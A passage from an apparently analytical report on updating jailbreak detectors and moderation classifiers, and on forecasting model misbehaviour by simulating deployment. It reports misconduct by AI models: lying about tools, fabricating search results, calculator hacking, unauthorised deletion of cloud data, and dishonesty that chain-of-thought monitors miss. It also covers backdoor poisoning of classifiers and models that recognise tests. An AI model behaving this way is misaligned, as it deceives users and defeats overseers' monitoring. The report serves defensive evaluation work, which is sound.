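Here *μ_c* is the average representation of the training prompts in class *c*, and *Σ* describes how much the representations vary in each direction, so that differences count for less in directions with more variation. If a prompt is further from both classes than 99% of the training prompts are from their nearest class, AdaptiveGuard treats it as unfamiliar and trains on it. This training changes only a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed.

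Yang and colleagues tested the detector on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten known types and 954 ordinary prompts, both safe and unsafe. It flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks, for an F1 score of 96.1%. Its training data helped somewhat, because it included 17,176 other jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar prompts.

The precision also depends on the test set, in which more than half the prompts were jailbreaks. The figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. If 1% of 100,000 prompts were jailbreaks, the detector would flag about 955 jailbreaks and about 3,400 ordinary prompts, so only about one flagged prompt in five would be a jailbreak. Harmless prompts of a new kind would probably raise more false alarms. Hua, Li and colleagues found that lightweight anomaly detectors for models that read images as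 well as text tend to confuse unfamiliar harmless inputs with malicious ones (*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*).

The next experiment avoided this problem by using only the jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged. For each type of attack, the researchers trained the filter on about 50 jailbreaks, one at a time, and tested it on 50 others after each step. The filter reached its best catch rate after a median of two prompts, with a range from two to 38. Llama Guard, updated the same way, needed a median of four. Both filters were slowest to learn attacks encoded in Base64 and attacks written in Zulu.

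These results show that a filter can learn a known type of jailbreak from very few correctly labelled examples, but not that it can safely choose and label its own examples. If a deployed filter labelled every unfamiliar prompt as an attack, it would learn to block questions from nurses or toxicologists as readily as new jailbreaks.

### Thresholds and memories that adapt

Other recent systems adapt something smaller than the classifier's weights. *RLShield* (Tong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) chooses a separate threshold for each prompt. It first calculates how a language model's weights would change if the model learned to answer the prompt with "Sure". It then compares this change with the changes for similar prompts known to be unsafe, which it finds in a store of about 50,000 labelled prompts. The similarity between the weight changes is the prompt's harmfulness score.

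A second model then sets the threshold, using features such as the prompt's meaning, length and emotional tone. It learns by reinforcement, receiving a reward *r* that depends on the distance *d* between the score and the threshold:

*r = min(10d, 1.5) if the decision is correct, and r = −1 − 5d if it is wrong*

If the score is 0.17 and the threshold is 0.12, the system flags the prompt with *d* = 0.05. The reward is then 0.5 if the prompt is harmful and −1.25 if it is harmless. The system therefore learns to make correct decisions by a large margin and to avoid confident mistakes.

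RLShield's best F1 scores on three benchmarks were 80.9%, 93.1% and 87.0%. With one of the language models, the variable threshold raised F1 on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, from 70.7% to 78.8%. But the threshold varies only between prompts, not over time. RLShield learns its policy from labelled data before release and doesn't update it afterwards. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the stored prompts may also become outdated.

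In the paper's closest test of a change in traffic, the threshold model was trained on WildGuard, another collection, and tested on ToxicChat. F1 was 69.5%, about the same as with a fixed threshold. The system caught slightly more harmful prompts than it did after training on ToxicChat, but its precision fell from 89.2% to 64.1%. Even this test was fairly easy, because the stored prompts came from both collections.

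*JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that updates its memory during use. The detector is for models that accept images, where an attacker can hide a harmful request in a picture. GPT-4o turned written content policies into 40 short concepts for each kind of harm, such as "data breaches" for privacy violations. The detector measures how closely an input resembles each concept in its memory. A small neural network is trained to reproduce the similarity patterns of safe inputs, so the detector treats an input as suspicious if the network reproduces its pattern badly.

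When an input triggers an update, the detector computes a weighted average of the stored concepts most similar to the input, subtracts that average from the input, and replaces the least-used concept with the remainder. This needs no labels or retraining. Nian and colleagues describe the trigger inconsistently, as low similarity to the memory in one place and a high top score in another.

Updating the memory raised the detector's AUC from 0.904 to 0.947 on one benchmark, from 0.838 to 0.945 on a second, and from 0.853 to 0.873 on a third. The third gain could be 0.09 instead of 0.02, because the paper's main results give an AUC of 0.947 for that benchmark.

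Replacing the least-used concept could be dangerous over a longer period. A detector that rarely receives requests about biological weapons could discard that concept because thousands of users had sent a new kind of harmless image. In *Reinforcement Learning–Guided Adaptive Tuning for Out-of-Distribution Harmful Text Detection*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues warn of a similar problem, that harmful-text detectors which adjust their parameters during use can adapt too much to individual examples. *SafetyMem* (2026) instead stores rules learned from earlier detection failures, so its updates depend on a person or system recognising those failures.

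### How realistic the tests were

The four main experiments differ in what they asked of an update:

| System | Attacks in the test | Source of labels | Harmless traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Response | New examples and altered versions of known attacks | A language model judged the responses | Same collection for training and testing |
| AdaptiveGuard | Ten known types, introduced one after another | Researchers knew that every update prompt was a jailbreak | Same collection throughout |
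| RLShield | Existing benchmarks | Benchmark labels, with no updates in use | Changed in the tests across collections |
| JailDAM | Existing benchmarks | No labels for the updates | Same collection throughout |

None of these experiments used attacks invented after the system was built. An altered attack written by the researchers is a harder test than a copy of the original, but a real attacker can keep trying until something works. The weekly self-training experiment on jailbreaks from 2023 did use real dates, though the people who wrote those jailbreaks weren't trying to beat its detector.

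A fairer test would split both the attacks and the harmless prompts by date, and count every human label the method needs. AdaptiveGuard's two-step adaptation would probably look less impressive if reviewers first had to find those two prompts among thousands of false alarms.

### Forgetting old threats

A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training it on a new jailbreak can change how it handles an old one. *Forgetting* is a loss of accuracy on earlier kinds of cases caused by training on new ones.

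Write *g_new* for the gradient of the loss on the new examples, which is the direction in the weights that increases that loss fastest, and *g_old* for the gradient on the old ones. A small training step of size *η* moves the weights by −*η g_new*. The loss on the old examples then changes by about

*−η (g_old · g_new)*

A training step on new examples also improves the classifier on old examples if the gradients of the new and old losses point in similar directions. If they point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative and the old loss rises, which a company won't notice if it measures only the new loss.

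*Replay* mixes old examples into the training data. If they have weight *λ*, the change in the old loss becomes

*−η (g_old · g_new + λ ‖g_old‖²)*

If *g_old · g_new* is −0.5 and *‖g_old‖²* is 1, the old loss rises by 0.5*η* at this step without replay. It stays level with *λ* = 0.5 and falls with a larger *λ*, but replay may make the step reduce the new loss by less.

Piet and colleagues used replay in its fullest form, training each weekly version of their jailbreak detector on all the earlier data. A company that can't do this can keep a smaller archive, but should choose the examples by type of threat. If an old exploit accounts for 20 of 20,000 examples, a random archive of 1,000 will contain only one on average. The archive also needs new labels when the content rules change.

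Another remedy is to restrict how the weights can change. AdaptiveGuard uses a method called *LoRA*, which leaves an existing matrix of weights *W* alone and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

*W′ = W + BA*

If *W* is 768 by 768, it contains 589,824 numbers. With AdaptiveGuard's inner dimension of 32, *B* and *A* together contain only 49,152. The update can still affect results on old prompts, but in fewer ways.

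Yang and colleagues compared LoRA with training all the weights. Both versions caught a median of 100% of the new jailbreaks. On the 954 ordinary prompts, the median F1 score was 0.852 with LoRA and 0.800 with full training. LoRA's scores varied by about 0.4 percentage points during the updates, so the updates seem to have caused very little forgetting.

The fully trained filter may have learned to flag almost every prompt, which would be a much worse failure than one would expect from its F1 score of 0.800. Of the ordinary prompts, 640 were unsafe and 314 were safe. If unsafe prompts are the positive class, a filter that flagged all 954 prompts would catch every unsafe one with a precision of 67%, giving an F1 score of 0.803. The fully trained filter scored 0.800 or 0.801 after every type of attack. Its updates contained only unsafe prompts, which could easily have taught it to flag almost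 everything. Separate miss and false positive rates would show whether it did.

Including harmless prompts in each update is an obvious precaution. Rapid Response used equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, and the filter's refusals barely rose. It didn't test whether the updated filter still caught other kinds of harmful request.

AdaptiveGuard's test of a long series of updates has a similar gap. One copy of the filter learned all ten types of attack in turn and caught 100% of each, but it was tested on each type just after training on that type. Measuring forgetting would have required testing the final version on all ten.

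### Cases the old version got right

Even an update that improves every overall measure can make some individual decisions worse. A *negative flip* is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied such cases in image classification and argued that reducing them can matter as much in practice as reducing the overall error. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) writes the definition as

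*ŷ_old(x) = y and ŷ_new(x) ≠ y*

where *y* is the correct label and *ŷ* is a version's prediction. A *positive flip* is the reverse. All other cases leave accuracy unchanged, so

*new accuracy − old accuracy = (positive flips − negative flips) / number of cases*

Take the classifier from the first example, which makes 545 mistakes on 100,000 prompts. The next table compares it with an invented new version.

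| | Both right | Only the new version right | Only the old version right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful prompts | 925 | 35 | 25 | 15 |
| 99,000 harmless prompts | 98,385 | 215 | 120 | 280 |

The new version catches 96% of harmful prompts instead of 95%, and it wrongly flags 400 harmless ones instead of 495. Its accuracy rises from 99.46% to 99.56%. But it makes 145 mistakes that the old version didn't.

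The 25 harmful prompts among them could all use one old jailbreak. Attackers often keep scripts that have stopped working, so they may soon find that this one works again. The 120 harmless prompts could come from a hospital whose staff had relied on the chatbot for months. A company that looked only at the overall rates would release the new version without knowing about either group.

A random audit of 2,000 prompts would find only about three negative flips. It takes fewer labels to run both versions on all 100,000 prompts and label only the 395 on which they disagree. With two possible labels, exactly one version is right about each of these, so they include all 145 negative flips and all 250 positive ones. This comparison shows which version makes fewer mistakes, but not how many either makes, because it misses the 295 mistakes they share.

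Yan and colleagues reduce negative flips by training the new version to agree with the old one, with extra weight on examples the old one got right. Without the extra weight, the new version would also learn to copy the old one's mistakes. They report that negative flips fell further, with no loss of accuracy, when the new version was trained to agree with a combination of several networks instead of one. This may be because any single network makes some decisions by chance, and averaging removes many of these. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) is a later paper on the same problem.

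A simpler safeguard for a moderation company is a permanent test set of known jailbreaks and of harmless prompts from important user groups. Staff can examine every negative flip on this set before releasing a new version. This would also help guard against the gradual loss that repeated approvals can allow. When content rules change, some flips are intentional, so the company has to update the test set's labels before checking for flips.

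A new version can also be easier to fool than the old one without making any new mistakes on ordinary test prompts. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training* calls it a *robustness negative flip* when an attacker can alter an input to fool the new version but couldn't do so with the old one. A fixed set of prompts won't reveal these flips, so people have to run new attacks on each version.

### Corrupted training data

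When a company trains a model on its traffic, some of the training data comes from attackers. *Data poisoning* means adding misleading examples to a model's training data. One possible aim is a *backdoor*, which makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a particular trigger. For example, a moderation classifier with a backdoor could pass harmful prompts that contain a certain phrase and handle all other prompts normally.

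Adding clean training data may not protect a model from poisoned examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They found that the number of poisoned documents needed to create a backdoor stayed nearly constant as the models and their training data grew. The largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the share of its documents that an attacker needed to control was about 43 times smaller.

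Most of these experiments concerned *pretraining*, in which a model first learns from a large body of general text. Updating a moderation classifier is much more like *fine-tuning*, the later training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues report the same pattern in fine-tuning, which makes the result relevant to classifiers built from language models. Piet and colleagues' detector has 3 billion parameters, which is within the range of sizes that Souly's team pretrained.

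AdaptiveGuard is much smaller than any of those models, and a probe is smaller still. The number of examples needed to corrupt them could be higher or lower, and it probably depends on the training method and the kind of damage an attacker wants. For example, a general loss of accuracy might well require a larger share of the data than a backdoor. The safest conclusion is that a low percentage of bad data doesn't prove that an update to a small classifier is safe.

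Update sets are also tiny compared with pretraining data, so a few bad examples can make up a large share of them. Synthetic variants make this worse. Rapid Response turns one observed attack into about 1,000 training prompts. If the judge had mistaken a harmless prompt for an attack, the filter would have been trained to block about 1,000 similar prompts. This could happen without an attacker.

The usual precautions are limits on sources, quarantine, trusted labels and rollback. Each has weaknesses, so a company should combine them.

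Limiting the number of examples from each source prevents one person from supplying much of an update's data. A company could accept at most five examples from any account and count near-identical prompts as one. The limit should be a fixed number, because Souly and colleagues' results suggest that a fixed percentage would let in too many examples from one account as the dataset grew. An attacker with many accounts can get around the limit, so new accounts might need a stricter one.

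The company can quarantine new examples, holding them for a while before adding them to the training data. During that time, it can look for unusual clusters and train two trial versions, one with the new batch and one without. Reviewers can then read the prompts on which the two versions disagree. The delay leaves users exposed to a genuine new jailbreak, but the company can block its most common wording with a temporary text pattern.

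Trusted labels come from reviewers who don't rely on the classifier's judgement. A random check of a batch finds widespread errors easily, but it can miss a few planted examples. If 10 of 5,000 examples are bad and reviewers check 300 at random, they will miss all 10 about 54% of the time. Reviewers should therefore read every original example before a language model generates variants of it. The company also needs a test set that nobody can influence by sending prompts to the service. Even this test set may not expose a backdoor, because ordinary test prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger.

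Rollback means returning to a version from before the bad data arrived. To make this possible, the company has to keep its old versions and record which examples went into each one. If the classifier labelled any of its own training data after the corruption, those labels are suspect too, so removing only the original bad examples isn't enough. Rollback brings back the old version's weaknesses, including vulnerability to jailbreaks that later updates had blocked. Before relying on an old version, the company should test it on current traffic and retrain it on the later examples that the company still trusts.

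## Forecasts from recent traffic, checked after release

A company that replaces its language model needs to know how often the new one will misbehave, but nobody has seen it with real users before release. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking used a method that Williams and colleagues call *deployment simulation*. The new model responds to users in recent conversations they had with the old one, so only the conversations can be out of date.

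### How the simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet, and add them to the list of categories.
4. Have a language model grade the replies for every category under fixed instructions. The share it flags in a category is the forecast, which the developer then freezes.
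5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

Write *h* for a conversation up to a user's message and *m(h)* for the probability that the new model's reply to it gets flagged. If *D_old* is the distribution of conversations with the old model and *D_new* is the distribution after release, then

*forecast = E_D_old[m(h)] and real rate = E_D_new[m(h)]*

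Both averages describe the new model, so if the simulation were perfect, they could differ only because of sampling error or a change in the conversations. Such a change is called covariate shift, and the forecast doesn't reweight the old conversations to correct for it. Some shift is unavoidable, because the old conversations contain the old model's earlier replies, and users might have responded differently to the new model's. The simulation also stops after one reply, though Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in preliminary experiments.

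The test used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. Eleven of the 20 categories concerned content such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. This was after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so the new forecasts can't have been fitted to those outcomes.

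Real conversations have another advantage over hand-written tests. Models often recognise hand-written tests as tests, and may behave differently in them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to tell tests from real use, classed at least 98.9% of the material from every group of traditional tests as a test, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

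### Predicting whether misbehaviour will rise or fall

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already used before releases. These prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, and they cover nine of the 20 categories, so three changes of model gave 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of the cases that changed this much.

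The gap comes partly from how ties were scored. Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremism, where none of the models gave an unsafe answer to any prompt. The prompts therefore predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation is right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blinded GPT-5.4 forecast. The simulation got all four right, and the difficult prompts got two right.

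A company also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so the results over all 27 cases, including the small changes, are a better guide to how far to trust a predicted rise or fall. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 20 cases (74%), and the difficult prompts did so in 16 (59%).

### Assuming that nothing changes

Predicting the actual rate is harder. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a forecaster could score well just by knowing which kinds of misbehaviour are common. GPT-5.4 mentioned being in a test in about 2 of every 100,000 replies and fabricated facts in about 320, and the earlier models showed broadly similar differences between categories.

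A fairer test compares the simulation with the assumption that each rate will stay where it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the rates that Williams and colleagues publish give a correlation with the real rates of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change assumption. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both, but the worst error is 21-fold for the simulation and about 5-fold for the no-change assumption.

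The next table shows some of the largest successes and failures, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
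| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, which the no-change assumption could not do. However, the simulation also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but the rate tripled.

For their formal test, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of cases. If the forecast is *p* and the real share is *q*, the loss per reply is

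*−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]*

When rates are small, the loss of a forecast *p* minus the loss of a baseline *b* is approximately

*q · ln(b / p) − (b − p)*

For calculator hacking, in units of one per 100,000, this is 35.2 × ln(11.0 / 1.7) − 9.3, or about 56 in favour of assuming no change. Fabricated facts add about 100 to that, and lying about tools subtracts about 97. The total over all 20 categories is about 65 in favour of assuming no change.

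If neither method were better, each category's difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The test therefore goes through all 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of signs. 66% of them favour the simulation at least as much as the real result did (*p* = 0.66), so the simulation did not beat the no-change assumption overall.

This result depends heavily on one category, fabricated facts. Without it, the total would favour the simulation by about 35. OpenAI has trouble measuring this category, and in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company suspects that its process for removing personal details from conversations causes false positives there.

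The same category explains why the result changed during the study. The original forecasts gave *p* = 0.64 and the blinded ones 0.20. Williams and colleagues then found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look much worse than it was. Correcting this gave the final 0.66. They also corrected a separate error in the difficult-prompts baseline, and the final comparison with that baseline favoured the simulation (*p* = 0.047). They don't treat that result as confirmed, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

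They point out that the simulation beat the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, and in only three of the other nine. This split is less informative than it looks, because sorting categories by how much they changed puts the no-change assumption's failures in one group and its successes in the other. Almost any reasonable alternative would do better in the first group. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% and 54% figures but left out the no-change comparison, which is the more demanding test.

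### Separating changed conversations from a bad simulation

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations have changed or because the simulation differs from the live product. To separate the causes, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered its own users' conversations. Write *r(5.4 → 5.2)* for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the forecast. Write *r(5.4 → 5.4)* for the rate when it answers its own, and *r(5.4)* for the real rate. Then

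*r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]*

The left-hand bracket measures the effect of changed traffic, because it compares two simulations that differ only in their conversations. The right-hand bracket measures the mismatch between the simulation and the product, because it compares simulated and real replies to the same traffic. The two effects can cancel, so a forecast can be exactly right by luck, for example if changed traffic halves it and the mismatch doubles it.

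Changes in the conversations caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold in any category. The mismatch caused the largest errors. For calculator hacking, the total error was 21-fold, so the mismatch must have contributed at least a factor of eight (21 / 2.5). Williams and colleagues suspect that the mismatch arose mainly because they generated the replies with different software from the live product's, a problem they have since corrected.

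This is the study's most direct evidence about staleness. The conversations used for the forecast dated from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, and the outcomes from 12 to 26 March. The gap of roughly two to three months had a limited effect on the forecast's accuracy, although a 2.5-fold error would still matter for a serious harm. The result covers only one pair of similar models, and a release that changed how people use ChatGPT could produce a much larger error.

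The effect of changed traffic can be measured only after release, but a company can check for a mismatch beforehand by simulating its current model on that model's own conversations. It can then use the result to correct the forecast:

*corrected forecast = real rate of old model × (simulated rate of new model / simulated rate of old model)*

For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.2's real rate was 56.0. The corrected forecast for GPT-5.4 is 54.4, much closer to its real rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. Across the nine categories for which Williams and colleagues publish all the necessary rates, the typical error (geometric mean) is about 1.4-fold with the correction, 1.5-fold for the original forecasts, and 1.6-fold under the no-change assumption. Nine categories are too few to establish that the correction works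 in general, and the correction assumes that the simulation distorts both models' rates by the same factor.

OpenAI now uses a similar comparison. It predicts changes by comparing simulations of the new and old models, so that errors common to both cancel out (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026).

### Simulating a coding agent

Mismatch is a bigger problem for models that act through tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result can depend on files or websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the forecast is meant to prevent.

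Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The model simulating the tools could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network services.

To test realism, GPT-5.4 compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and judged which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had them all. Perfect imitation would give 50%. The 49.5% came after eight rounds of improving the instructions for both models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, the figure was 42%, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge.

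A simulation could look real to a judge and still produce the wrong rate of misbehaviour, so the rates need their own check. When GPT-5.4 redid its own earlier tasks in simulation, the simulated rates were close to the real ones. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take serious unauthorised actions, such as deleting cloud data, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' real use. This result is encouraging, but it was not purely a forecast from an old model's traffic, because some of the simulated tasks came from employees' use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

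### How recent the conversations should be

A long window of old conversations gives a larger sample and evens out seasonal effects, such as the winter break in coursework, but a short, recent window should be closer to the traffic after release. Williams and colleagues used the long window and later thought the short one might have been better.

They changed their minds after looking at weekly rates. In a typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next. Only the largest changes were bigger between models. The same model may misbehave at different rates in different weeks because the conversations change, in which case the newest conversations should give the best forecast.

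But OpenAI also changes the system prompt and other settings while a model is in service, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this confounds the comparison. If a new system prompt halved the rate of needless confirmation requests in the fourth week, for example, a simulation would need that prompt to reproduce the drop, and newer conversations alone might make little difference.

Chance also makes weekly rates vary. If GPT-5.2's 200,000 conversations were spread evenly over its window of just over seven weeks, each week would have about 27,000. A behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies would then appear about three times a week. One week might easily have one case and the next five, even if the underlying rate stayed the same. Differences between whole deployments are calculated from many more conversations and are therefore less noisy, so the comparison makes weekly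 variation look larger relative to them.

Williams and colleagues didn't compare forecasts made from the newest conversations with those made from the whole window, which would have tested the idea directly. They also left GPT-5.4 out of the weekly analysis because its data covered only two weeks. Preferring the newest data is sensible when the sample is large enough, but this study offers only weak evidence for it.

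### Forecasts from conversations that are years old

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024, and compared the results with the real rates in ChatGPT. Forecasts from these much older conversations had a mean error of 2.44-fold, against 1.75-fold for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

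Conversations two to three years old were therefore still useful, which is surprising given how much people's use of ChatGPT has changed. One reason may be that much misbehaviour depends more on the model than on the exact request. A model that tends to invent facts can do so whether the user asks about a recipe or a tax form.

The difference between 2.44 and 1.75 doesn't isolate the effect of age, because WildChat differs from current traffic in other ways too. Its users agreed to make their conversations public, so they may have avoided sensitive subjects. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the earlier replies in its conversations, and it contains little tool use. A sample of private ChatGPT traffic from 2023 might have done better or worse than WildChat.

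Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models, adding GPT-5 and the older o3. Their figures differ from those of Williams and colleagues because they used more models and 19 categories. The correlation between the WildChat forecasts and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That would be too imprecise for a company deciding whether a harm affects 5 or 50 users in 100,000.

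The forecasts were worst for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect most closely with agents, including lying about tools and claiming to work in the background. They report errors about 37 times as large in these six as in the other categories. They also report an average error of 3.6-fold over the eight misalignment categories, which include all six, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. An error factor can't be below 1, so if the six averaged 37 or more, the average over all eight would be at least 28. Sheahan and Carroll may have used different kinds of average, one of them dominated by a few very large errors. It is still plausible that old chats forecast agents' behaviour poorly, since about two thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample had no more than two user messages.

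Calculator hacking, one of the six categories, is an exception because GPT-5.1 did it at a similar rate on WildChat conversations and in real use. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new kind of misbehaviour if they contain requests that trigger it.

Another obstacle for outside researchers is that they usually can't see a model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before replying. In Williams and colleagues' study, hiding it from the grader raised the mean error for misalignment from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference was not statistically significant. In Sheahan and Carroll's, the error rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. For concealed uncertainty, it roughly tripled. A grader that sees only a confident reply has little evidence that the model was uncertain.

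### When the measuring method changes

A forecast can be checked only if the developer measures the real rate the same way. OpenAI made forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but by the GPT-5.6 card in June it had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't score the forecasts fairly. OpenAI intends to make such checks possible in future.

Such changes can have a large effect on the published forecasts. In April, OpenAI forecast that 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would violate its harassment policy. In June, it forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it found no significant difference in harassment between the two models in simulations. Most of the sixfold drop therefore probably came from changes in measurement, or perhaps in traffic, rather than from a better model.

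A company can avoid this by keeping the old graders and simulation software and running them on the new model's traffic until it has scored the old forecast. It can run the improved versions alongside them to make the next forecast.

According to the June card, the new simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's real rates with a median error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. These figures measure only the mismatch between the simulation and the live product. They don't include the effect of changed conversations, so the full forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol could have larger errors.

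OpenAI also tested each predicted change at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so chance alone could have produced one or two significant results. Only two predicted changes in disallowed content were significant. One was a 40% rise in sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, so that prediction needs confirmation from real traffic.

### Misbehaviour the forecasts can miss

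Graders can go out of date as models change, even if the graders' instructions stay the same. Many of OpenAI's graders rely on the model's chain of thought to detect dishonesty. In tests where a coding task was impossible or the tools failed, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less of GPT-5.6 Sol's dishonesty than GPT-5.5's, because GPT-5.5 more often wrote explicitly that it would answer as though it had made the changes. The simulation's graders also see the reply, so they would probably lose less accuracy. But *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers its newest model harder to monitor through its chain of thought, so the problem may be growing. A forecast of less dishonesty could therefore reflect a less accurate grader rather than a more honest model.

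The ChatGPT study also leaves out much of OpenAI's traffic. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, traffic from outside developers' software, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. If people who want to hide a harmful request tend to use temporary chats, the true rate of harmful replies could be higher than both the forecast and the rate measured after release to check it.

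Measuring rare misbehaviour takes very large samples. According to OpenAI, the simulations couldn't be expected to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. By the rule of three, a million replies without a failure would rule out only rates above about three per million. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling to find more of these cases. When a single case would be a disaster, developers still need people who deliberately try to provoke the failure.

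The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. Williams and colleagues found none in GPT-5.4's real traffic, and set 2.86 per 100,000 replies as the lowest rate at which the audit would find a new kind. At that rate, 700,000 conversations would contain about 20 cases, with a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. The calculation assumes that the audit notices every new kind with at least ten cases. The only evidence for this is that the audit, run in retrospect, would have found calculator hacking, which was unusually common in GPT-5.1. Observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges about its own alignment tests.

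Old logs also can't contain situations that a new tool creates. If a company gives its model access to users' bank accounts for the first time, no earlier conversation will show what happens when a transfer fails halfway. Newer conversations or reweighting wouldn't solve this. The company would have to invent test cases, or release the tool to a small group first and use that group's conversations for the next forecast.

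All of these results come from OpenAI, which built the models, the simulation and the graders. As of October 2026, no outside group appears to have replicated them. Researchers can repeat the WildChat simulations on models whose developers sell access, and Sheahan and Carroll did so for 15 models from four companies. But they had no real rates for the other companies' models, so they could rank the models but not check any forecast. For a proper replication, another developer would need to freeze forecasts for its next model, then publish how well they matched its real traffic and how they compared with assuming that nothing would change.

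## Developers' reports on keeping deployed classifiers current

Most public accounts of how companies update their item scorers also come from the companies themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each described classifiers that screen real conversations, but the companies get their training labels in very different ways.

### Choosing live traffic for people to label

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service, which checks text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Harmful examples were hard to find in live traffic. Only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm, so annotators labelling prompts at random would read about 2,500 to find each example.

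OpenAI used *active learning*, in which the current classifier helps determine what people label next. In each round, the latest classifier scored a large random sample of live traffic. OpenAI then picked three sets of examples to label: a random set, a set drawn from examples with high scores, and the examples with scores closest to 0.5. Only the random set can include harmful text to which the classifier gave a very low score.

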